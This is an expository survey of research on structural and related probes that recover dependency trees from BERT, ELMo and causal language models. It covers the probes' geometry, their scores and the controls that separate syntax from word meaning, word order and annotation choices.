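*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) gives a simple way to represent any tree as points in ordinary space, so that the squared distance between two points equals the distance between the words in the tree. The root goes at the origin. Each other word goes one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to every direction used so far. The example sentence has five links, so it needs five dimensions.

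| Word | Head | Position | Squared length | Depth in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rust | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| keys | rust | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The | keys | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cabinet | keys | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| to | cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| the | cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The path from one word to another has one unit step per link, and all the steps are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the two words' vectors equals the number of links. For example, the path from *The* to *to* has three links and runs through *keys* and *cabinet*, and the difference between the two vectors is (0, −1, 1, 1, 0), which has a squared length of 3. The subject *keys* is at squared distance 1 from *rust*, and the attractor *cabinet* is at squared distance 2. For paths that start at the root,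 the same argument shows that the squared length of a word's vector equals the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root.

Unsquared distances cannot reproduce a parse tree exactly if any word has three or more links. In the example, *keys* is linked to *rust*, *The* and *cabinet*. Each of these should be 1 away from *keys* and 2 away from the other two. For *rust* and *The* to be at these distances, they must lie on a straight line with *keys* in the middle. The same holds for *rust* and *cabinet*. But then *The* and *cabinet* are both at the point directly opposite *rust*, so the distance between them is 0 instead of 2. Unsquared distances can exactly reproduce only chains, which are trees where no word has more than two links.

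Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances worked better in practice, but did not know why. The recipe is a possible explanation. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power below 2, there is some tree that the distances cannot reproduce. Any power above 2 works for every tree, but no simple description of the resulting geometry is known.

This arrangement might also be easy for a network to approximate. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the network would only need to place each word one unit from its head in a random direction, which requires only local information about the word and its head. This suggests how a model could store trees, but doesn't show that BERT does so.

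BERT's vectors only roughly match the ideal. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's trained matrix to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared length of each type of link. The averages should all be 1, but they ranged from about 1.2 (for adverbial clauses, among others) to about 2.5 (for passive auxiliaries, among others). Prepositions were often unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. Coenen and colleagues read these systematic differences as a sign that BERT represents something quantitative that dependency grammar leaves out. The differences could also reflect the limits of fitting one linear map to every construction in English.

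### From distances to a tree

Predicted distances are not exact, so the researcher cannot recover the tree by linking the pairs at distance 1. The usual solution is to take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and link each pair unless this would close a loop.

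Suppose a probe gets every distance in the example right except two. It predicts 1.5 instead of 1 for *keys* and *rust*, and 1.2 instead of 2 for *cabinet* and *rust*. The procedure first accepts the four correct links at distance 1. It then links *cabinet* to *rust* and rejects the true link between *keys* and *rust*, because those two words are already connected through *cabinet*. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree, which here is four out of five, or 80%.

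The other measure for distances is a rank correlation, which Hewitt and Manning call DSpr (distance Spearman). A Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists and equals 1 if the orders are identical. For *rust*, the predicted distances wrongly place *cabinet* nearer than *keys*, and the correlation over the other five words is 0.81. Hewitt and Manning compute a correlation for each word, average over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

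Neither measure accounts for the direction of a link. A separate depth probe provides direction using another matrix, B, trained so that ‖B h_i‖² approximates the depth of word i. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Hewitt and Manning score this probe by how often the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and by NSpr (norm Spearman), the rank correlation between true and predicted depths.

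Taking square roots of the predicted distances would not change their order, so the tree and both rank correlations would stay the same. The squaring matters only when fitting B to the tree distances.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, with trees in the older Stanford scheme. They chose four baselines that contain information useful for parsing but should not contain trees:

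- a chain that links each word to the next
- ELMo's bottom layer, which has no context
- an average of those context-free vectors over the sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each position of distance
- an LSTM layer with random weights on top of the context-free vectors, as large as ELMo's own

| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
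| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain's score means that nearly half of all links in this treebank join neighbouring words, so a UUAS of 50 is little better than linking each word to the next. The low score of ELMo's context-free layer shows that the probe cannot learn to parse from word identity alone. This comparison matters because Hewitt and Liang's selectivity test uses labels for individual words and does not directly apply to whole trees.

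The random LSTM is the most informative baseline for ELMo. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first LSTM layer but none of the training, so training accounts for about 17 points of UUAS. The random LSTM's trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. The table contains no random transformer, so it does not show how much of BERT's score comes from the architecture.

The root scores also show that depth is much simpler to predict than distance. Even with context-free vectors, the probe identifies the root in more than half of the sentences, presumably because roots are usually verbs and the probe can recognize verbs.

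The best layers are in the middle of each network or a little above it. They are layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. UUAS stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, and this limit was about the same for ELMo and both versions of BERT. Hewitt and Manning did not explain the similarity, but the geometry may account for some of it. Representing a tree of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words, whichever model the vectors come from.

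The distances may also explain agreement, since the verb should be nearer to its subject than to any attractor. Stanford NLP illustrated this with BERT-large on four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together, though other links were wrong, including one between *the* and a verb. Four sentences are weak evidence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, later found that probes often misparse sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are big* by linking the attractor to the verb.

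### A parser with the same matrix

The structural probe was a new kind of model, and nobody had used its training loss for parsing. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, tested whether the novelty was useful. They kept the matrix B and the distance formula but replaced the loss with a standard one from parsing, the structured perceptron:

total predicted distance along the true tree − total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree.

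With the faulty predictions above, the distances in the true tree add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 and those in the minimum spanning tree to 5.2, so the loss is 0.3. If the distance from *keys* to *rust* fell to 1.1, the two trees would be the same and the loss would be zero. The predicted distance from *cabinet* to *rust* would still be 1.2 instead of 2, which the structural probe would count as an error, but the parser only requires linked words to be nearer than the alternatives.

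Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, using UD treebanks for nine of them. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. When the researchers replaced both methods' predicted distances with counts of links in their predicted trees, the difference in rank correlation almost disappeared, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

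Each model therefore did best on the measure closest to its training target. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because it is well understood and nobody had shown why the correlation over all pairs should matter more. One of their reviewers objected that the parser's loss requires the answer to be a tree, so the parser cannot show that a probe discovered trees on its own. They replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, expressed as distances.

 

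Changing only the loss gave an 11-point gain, twice the gap between ELMo and BERT-large in Hewitt and Manning's table. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only with the same probe, loss and treebank, and a structural probe's UUAS is a lower bound on how many links a linear map can recover. Testing whether the vectors encode the geometry of the whole tree requires the distance loss and the correlation, but the parser is enough to test whether the links are recoverable. Hewitt and Manning had already written that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, and that they were testing the stricter claim about geometry.

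### Rotation and scaling

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, made the matrix easier to interpret. Any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretching or shrinking of each coordinate, then another rotation. The last rotation doesn't affect distances, so they dropped it. Their orthogonal probe learns one rotation and a list of scaling factors, and a factor near zero means the probe ignores that dimension.

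On BERT-large and UD trees, the rank correlation for tree distance was 0.842 with the orthogonal probe and 0.843 with the ordinary one. Scaling without rotation reached only 0.513, so the information about trees does not line up with BERT's own coordinates. As a control, both probes were also trained on random trees and tested on how well they fitted their own training data. The correlation was lower with the orthogonal probe than with the ordinary one, at 0.220 against 0.242 for distance and 0.136 against 0.206 for depth, so the constraint made it somewhat harder to memorize trees.

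The scaling factors also show which dimensions each property uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one shared rotation for several tasks, including predicting the distance between words in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. Tree distance used 126 dimensions and tree depth used 62, with 48 in common. Neither shared any dimension with the WordNet tasks. Tree distance shared 23 dimensions with linear distance, a first sign that the probe's syntax is hard to separate from word order.

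Depth needed fewer dimensions than distance. With a penalty that pushed most scaling factors to zero, one dimension gave a correlation of 0.822 for depth, while 14 dimensions gave 0.746 for distance. This fits how the tasks differ, since depth is one number per word and distance depends on every pair of words.

### Curved and non-linear distances

Nothing guarantees that a linear map is the right way to read trees from a network. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, changed the distance formula without adding parameters. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF), which turns the linear probe's squared distance into

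2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. They followed Hall Maudslay and colleagues' design in six languages. UUAS rose in all six, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. The RBF version had the best DSpr in only two of the languages, and in English the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least some syntax non-linearly. They point out that the RBF formula resembles attention, which sets the weights a transformer layer uses to mix word vectors. The resemblance is loose, because it assumes vectors of equal length and because attention uses two matrices where the probe uses one. Coenen and colleagues found separate evidence that attention weights reflect syntax. They gave a linear classifier all the attention weights between two words in BERT-base, and it detected with 85.8% accuracy whether the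 words were linked, where guessing would give 50%.

A simpler explanation for the gain in UUAS may be that the RBF probe, like the parser, concentrates on nearby words. The RBF value can never exceed 2, so the probe cannot match long tree distances, and training has little effect on pairs that are far apart. The parser gained more than twice as much in English with a purely linear map, so the RBF result is not strong evidence that the links are stored non-linearly.

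Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tried a curved space instead. The number of nodes in a full tree grows exponentially with depth, and the volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, whereas volume in ordinary space grows much more slowly. They used the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which all points lie within a radius of 1 and distances stretch towards the edge. A point at radius 0.5 is about 1.1 from the centre, and a point at radius 0.99 is about 5.3 from it. Their probe maps BERT's vectors into a 64-dimensional ball and fits the squared hyperbolic distance to the tree distance.

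| Vectors (Penn Treebank) | UUAS, ordinary space | UUAS, hyperbolic space |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The hyperbolic probe scored higher than the ordinary probe on trained contextual embeddings and lower on the two baselines, so it is not simply a stronger parser. Its advantage was largest for long sentences and for link types that tend to span many words. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the hyperbolic probe's scores approached those of the ordinary probe. Unlike the RBF probe, it also improved the rank correlation, from 0.85 to 0.88 for BERT-base.

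The comparison is limited because it leaves out the random LSTM, which was the strongest baseline in tests of the ordinary probe. Chen and colleagues also attribute the ordinary probe's lower scores to the difficulty of fitting trees into flat space, but flat space can represent any tree exactly if distances are squared and there are enough dimensions. The better scores show only that the curved map fits BERT's vectors more closely.

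### Angles for the type and direction of a link

Distance shows that *keys* and *rust* are linked, but not that *keys* is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds this information with the polar probe. The probe still uses a single matrix B, but it also uses the direction of the difference B(h_i − h_j) between two linked words.

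The extra part of the loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For each two links in the training data, the loss is

(cosine similarity − target)²,

where the target is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The probe minimizes this together with the distance loss. To label a new link, it compares the difference vector with the average vector for each type and picks the type with the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. The sign then indicates which of the two words is the head.

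The two parts of the loss can conflict. The links from *The* to *keys* and from *the* to *cabinet* are both determiner links, so their vectors should be parallel. If they were exactly parallel and of equal length, the two determiners would be as far apart as *keys* and *cabinet*, at squared distance 1, although their true tree distance is 3. The probe therefore can't fully satisfy both parts whenever a type of link occurs twice in a sentence. In practice the conflict did little harm, since the polar probe's UUAS matched that of the structural probe.

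Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well angles separate link types on the English Web Treebank. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that two links of the same type are more similar in direction than two links of different types, so 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw vectors 80%. A polar probe on a model with random weights scored 50%. The researchers suggest that the raw vectors do well because words of the same part of speech cluster together. A subject link usually joins a noun to a verb, so part of the polar probe's success may also come from parts of speech.

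They also built 100 sentences like *The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher*, along with shorter versions. The words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement whether or not the extra clause was present. The best number of dimensions was about 128, close to the limit for the structural probe.

### Scores for causal models

The labeled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of links for which the probe gets the words, direction and type right. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests, BERT-large scored 70.2. Two causal models from 2023 scored lower, Llama-2-7B at 62.9 and Mistral-7B at 60.6, although each has about twenty times as many parameters. All three did best at layer 16, which is two thirds of the way up BERT-large and halfway up the other two.

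The gap likely arises because a causal model cannot use later words, so only its vector for *rust* can reflect the link between *keys* and *rust*, whereas in BERT both words' vectors can. Diego-Simón and colleagues write that the polar code becomes more precise in the latest models, but these scores are not evidence that newer causal models surpass BERT.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran the widest comparison, covering 32 open models, 21 of them causal. The causal models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, both released in 2024. The team trained structural probes with 256 dimensions on the Penn Treebank, using UD trees from an automatic parser. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its contextual one to reduce the influence of word meaning. For most models, UUAS peaked in the first half of the layers.

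They also trained orthogonal probes and a probe that predicts each word's head. Across the models, the orthogonal probe's scores closely followed the structural probe's, even though it could use every dimension. The head probe generally scored higher than both, although it also had to get the direction of each link right. The comparison is inexact because the head probe's score counts punctuation and the other two probes' scores do not. Still, the result agrees with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on links recovers more of them than a probe trained on distances.

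## Whether the recovered trees reflect syntax or its correlates

A probe can recover correct links using cues that have little to do with syntax. In *The keys to the cabinet rust*, metal keys are more likely to rust than a wooden cabinet, so word meaning favours the right subject. Adjacency can also help the probe link *The* to *keys*. Researchers have tried to separate such cues from syntax by removing or varying one cue at a time. Others have changed the annotation scheme or used methods that don't require a trained probe.

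### Word meaning

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences containing pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. One of their sentences begins *I povicated your briticists*. In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs wherever they had a pseudoword of the same grammatical form. The function words, regular endings and trees stayed the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should score equally well on the original and altered sentences.

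"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) trained two probes, the structural probe and the parser that uses the same matrix, on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences whose content words had been replaced with pseudowords. The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2. With the parser, UUAS was an average of 15.4 points lower on the pseudoword sentences across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher on these sentences than a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with position vectors.

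The structural probe's score is the rank correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones. The baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a chain that links each word to the next. BERT's lead was small even on ordinary sentences because trees of the same length tend to have similar distances.

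The probes clearly use more than syntax, but the 15.4-point drop may overstate how much they depend on meaning. Neither the models nor the probes were trained on the pseudowords, so the vectors may have been unusual in ways unrelated to meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the drop may be due to the probes rather than the models. They would have preferred to train the probes on pseudowords too, but did not have enough of them.

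Diego-Simón and colleagues measured the surprisal of real words, −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives a word in its context. Surprisal had little effect on whether a probe found a link, and they expect nonsensical sentences to hurt probes' performance less than long or deep links do. An unexpected word can still make sense, so high surprisal does not necessarily indicate nonsense. But if unlikely combinations of real words do little harm, some of the drop in performance on pseudowords probably comes from their unfamiliarity.

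Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also object that undirected, unlabelled trees are a very reduced form of syntax. A sentence of n words has n^(n−2) possible trees of this kind, which is only 125 for five words, and some are much more common than others. Choosing a root and giving each link one of 36 types raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. Guessing the right tree from typical shapes is much harder with so many possibilities. The polar probe partly answers this objection, because it also predicts the types and directions of links.

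### Word order

A preference for short links would produce many correct ones, since 48.9% of the links in the Penn Treebank join neighbouring words. But it cannot account for all of BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5. Even if the probe found every link between neighbours, it must also have found at least (82.5 − 48.9) / (100 − 48.9), or 66%, of the longer links.

Distance still has a strong effect on accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues checked individual links in trees that probes predicted from the vectors of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In natural text, accuracy fell with the linear distance between the words and the depth of the head in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did no better than the raw vectors.

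Long links in natural text also tend to occur in complicated sentences, so the researchers generated 80,000 simple ones to vary one property at a time. In *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two kinds of nested sentence help separate the effect of distance from that of depth. In *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*, every subject is next to its verb, and accuracy generally fell with depth but recovered somewhat in the innermost clause. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the deepest subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are also the closest together. Accuracy was higher for the inner pairs in this second kind of sentence, so distance mattered more than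 depth there.

Nouns other than the subject also caused errors. When the probe wrongly linked the verb to a noun like *cabinet*, it tended to keep the link to the subject and lose the link to the preposition. BERT did this less than the causal models. The polar probe made more errors when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, as in *The keys to the cabinets rust*. In agreement tests, by contrast, nouns that differ in number from the subject, called attractors, cause the errors.

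The contrast probably arises because *cabinets* could be the subject of *rust*, while *cabinet* could not. This could also explain why ungrammatical verb forms led to more wrong links. The probe's output therefore seems to depend on grammatical number as well as nearness. Diego-Simón and colleagues could not tell whether the errors come from the language models or from the probes, whose training data is mostly short links.

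Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on five models, including BERT-base, GPT-2 and the newer ModernBERT, and calculated the share of each type of link that the probes recovered. The probes recovered the largest share for fixed expressions such as *as well as* and for the auxiliaries of passive verbs. They recovered the smallest share for links between clauses, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*. Frequency does not explain the difference, since the training data had 7,448 passive-auxiliary links and 6,210 adverbial-clause links.

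Three properties of a link type together accounted for 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores. The most important was the average logarithm of the linear distance. With natural logarithms, doubling the typical distance goes with a loss of about 17 points. For a given average, types whose distances varied more scored higher, probably because they include more short links. The third property was the diversity of the heads,

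H = −Σ over x of p(x) log₂ (Σ over y of Z(x, y) p(y)),

where p(x) is the share of links of that type whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words from 0 to 1. If a type has two equally common heads, H is 1 bit when the words are unrelated and 0 when their vectors are identical. Each extra bit went with a loss of about 8 points.

Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect of diversity as a measure of how far the models fall short of abstract syntax, in which being a subject doesn't depend on the verb. The effect had the same direction in all five models. But a single linear map is also harder to fit to many different heads, so the probe could be responsible for part of the shortfall.

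### Models trained on shuffled text

A more drastic test removes word order from the language model's training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. For some versions they kept short runs of words together, and for another they replaced the sentences with words drawn at random according to their frequency.

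They then gave all the models normal sentences and trained probes to find each word's head. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words for which the probe finds the correct head. They also ran an agreement test in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the UAS on the Penn Treebank and the accuracy on the agreement test.

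| Training text | UAS, probe with hidden layers | UAS, linear probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled, runs of two words kept | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

Parsing scores are nearly the same after normal training and after training on shuffled runs of four words, while agreement drops by 24 points. In the last row, a probe still reached a UAS of 80.1 on a model that was never trained on sentences, so the probe must have learned most of the parsing from its own 39,832 annotated sentences. Without such a comparison, a high score from this kind of probe is weak evidence about the language model.

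Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked language models succeed mostly because they learn statistics about which words occur together. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled training text still contained information about word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in order, and a model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance, and sentence length is related to which words occur.

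To check what the shuffled models had retained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model trained on fully shuffled sentences and 50% for a model without position vectors. In small models they trained themselves, shuffling the text after splitting it into subword pieces removed much, but not all, of the pattern in the position vectors.

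They then repeated the parsing test with the bilinear probe of Hewitt and Liang and sorted the links by length. The fully shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between neighbouring words. This helps to reconcile the two papers, because these links make up a large part of any parsing score, and rough information about word position and which words go together can be enough to recover them, but not to handle agreement across an intervening noun.

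Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a structural probe to the fully shuffled model and reached a UUAS of only 9.3, against 81.5 for BERT-base. They conclude that none of their findings can come from word statistics alone. But the score is suspiciously low. A random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, so it would recover about 10% of the links in a 20-word sentence. Even ELMo's context-free layer reached 26.8 with the same kind of probe. The result may reflect a problem in fitting the probe to this model, and it needs repeating before it can be treated as strong evidence.

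### The annotation scheme

A tree score also depends on the annotation scheme. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of UD, makes many function words heads. In *The keys to the cabinet rust*, SUD attaches *cabinet* to *to* and *to* to *keys*, as the older Stanford scheme does.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) extended the structural probe to produce directed trees, then fitted it to BERT and ELMo in 13 languages using both Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) trees. UD fitted better overall, and by a wide margin in Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better in Basque, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference. UD's advantage was most notable for determiners and for prepositions and similar words.

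Probes may favour UD because its trees are flatter, not because the models analyse sentences as UD does. Probes do worse on deeper structures, and SUD trees are taller wherever function words are common. In the example, the deepest word is three links from the root in UD and four in SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the preference for UD correlated strongly with this difference in height. In languages like Finnish, which use endings in place of many function words, the two schemes give trees of similar height, and probes score similarly on both.

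### Structure that tree distance leaves out

If a probe recovered only UD distance, it should give the same average distance to word pairs that are equally far apart in UD. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) looked for differences in probe distance where UD distance is the same. They trained structural probes on 13 causal models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and measured distances in 1,000 sets of three questions. The baseline was the bare clause, which has neither tense nor *to*.

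| Type of clause | Example | Pronoun to second verb | *What* to pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | *What did she see him eat?* | baseline | baseline |
| Infinitival | *What did she expect him to eat?* | longer in all 13 models | longer in 10 models |
| Finite | *What did she think he ate?* | shorter in all 13 models | longer in all 13 models |

By their count, the pronoun and the second verb are one link apart in all three questions, and *what* and the pronoun are two links apart. The distance from pronoun to verb changed modestly but consistently. Across the models, the typical change ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 in finite clauses and from +0.08 to +0.31 in infinitival ones, where baseline distances were about 2 to 3.

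Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, which are the stages in which the grammar builds a sentence in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory. Once a phase is complete, later steps can no longer reach most of its contents. On their analysis, a finite clause has an inner phase around the verb and an outer phase around the whole clause. An infinitival clause has only the inner phase, and a bare clause has neither.

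The edge of the inner phase separates the pronoun from the verb, which would push their vectors apart in infinitival clauses. In finite clauses, the outer phase encloses both words, which would pull their vectors back together. When the clause is finite, *what* must also cross more phases to reach the front of the question, which fits its greater distance from the pronoun.

Chen and Chin assume that words in the same completed phase have more similar vectors. This is an extra assumption, as they acknowledge, because phase theory restricts the operations of a grammar and does not cover distances in a neural network. Even with this assumption, the finite result follows only if the outer phase draws the vectors together more strongly than the inner phase pushes them apart, and the theory does not specify either strength. They call their account one possible explanation.

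Simpler explanations account for much of the result. The infinitival clause has *to* between the pronoun and the verb, and probe distances tend to grow with linear distance. The finite clause has an ordinary subject, *he*, and a past-tense verb, while *him* is the form of an object. To check whether the first verb was responsible, Chen and Chin used *expect* in both *expect he ate* and *expect him to eat*. The distance was still longer in the infinitival clause in all 13 models, but linear distance predicts that too. In four of the models, the distance in the finite clause was no longer shorter than in the bare clause.

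Also, the UD distances may not have been equal. For three of their four infinitival verbs (*want*, *allow* and *need*), Chen and Chin describe *him* as the object of the first verb. A tree that follows this description links *him* to *allow* and puts it two links from *eat*. They checked the distances with an automatic parser that uses a Stanford-style scheme, not against the UD trees used to train the probes. If the UD trees treat *him* as an object after *see* as well, the pronoun and verb are two links apart in the bare and infinitival clauses and one link apart in the finite clause. Together with the intervening *to*, this would produce exactly the observed order. It would not explain why *what* is farther from the pronoun in finite clauses, since the same trees would put them closer together.

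Chen and Chin's last experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They took the vector for *think* from one question and substituted it for the vector for *expect* in an infinitival question. The words of the second question did not change, so any effect must come from the inserted vector. They predicted that the pronoun would move closer to the second verb and farther from *what*, and that the reverse swap would have the opposite effects.

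Eight of the 13 models showed all four predicted shifts, and 11 showed both shifts in at least one of the two swaps. The shifts were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Swaps between verbs of the same class, such as *think* and *believe*, had smaller effects with no consistent direction. In two models the distance from *what* changed in the wrong direction in both swaps, and in three others the pronoun moved away from the second verb instead of closer to it. The test was fairly generous, since it counted the largest significant effect among three neighbouring layers.

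The patching result is good evidence that the models' vectors for later words depend on what kind of clause the first verb takes, and that surface differences such as *to* are not the whole explanation. But any theory of grammar distinguishes *think*, which takes a full clause, from *expect*, which can take an object and an infinitive. A simple notion of clause membership also predicts that words in the same finite clause will be closer together than words in different clauses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for structure beyond tree distance than for phases. A better test of phase theory would use sentences where phases and ordinary clause boundaries predict different results.

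### Trees without a trained probe

A trained probe can learn part of the task from annotated trees, as the shuffled models show. Some researchers have therefore tried to read trees from a model more directly. One place to look is a transformer's attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of these weights. (These have nothing to do with the heads of phrases.)

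*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found attention heads in BERT that specialize in particular types of dependency link. For many other types, even the best head was only slightly better than a simple baseline, so the paper did not claim that any single head captures the structure of the whole sentence.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached a similar conclusion with BERT and RoBERTa. They extracted dependencies in two ways, by linking each word to the word it attended to most and by building the spanning tree with the largest total attention weight. Some attention heads recovered particular types of Universal Dependencies relation significantly better than the baselines, but none parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Fine-tuning on an acceptability task, which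 should reward syntactic knowledge, changed these results little.

These results don't require a trained probe, but they still require annotated trees, which researchers use to find the best attention head for each type of link. A model the size of BERT-base has 144 attention heads, so a few may match a common pattern by chance, especially for links that span a nearly fixed distance. The failure to find whole trees is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent syntax, because different heads may handle different links, and the vectors can contain information that no single set of attention weights shows.

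Wu and colleagues (2020) instead measured how much one word affects another, with a method called perturbed masking. To find the effect of *rust* on *keys*, they would mask *keys* and record BERT's vector at that position, then mask *rust* as well and record the vector at the same position again. The distance between the two vectors is the effect. After repeating this for every pair of words, they used a parsing algorithm to find the tree with the largest total effect. The trees were better than baselines without linguistic information.

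This method needs no annotated trees, but a strong effect of one word on the prediction of another may not be syntactic. *Rust* may change the prediction for *keys* because metal things rust, or because the two words often occur together. The method also relies on BERT's use of the context on both sides of a masked word, so it does not work the same way for causal models.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a linear map without using syntactic trees. They started from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT replace the content words one by one, producing six new sentences per original with roughly the same structure. They then trained the map so that the difference between two words' vectors would be similar to the difference between the corresponding words' vectors in another version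 of the sentence, and less similar to differences from sentences with other structures.

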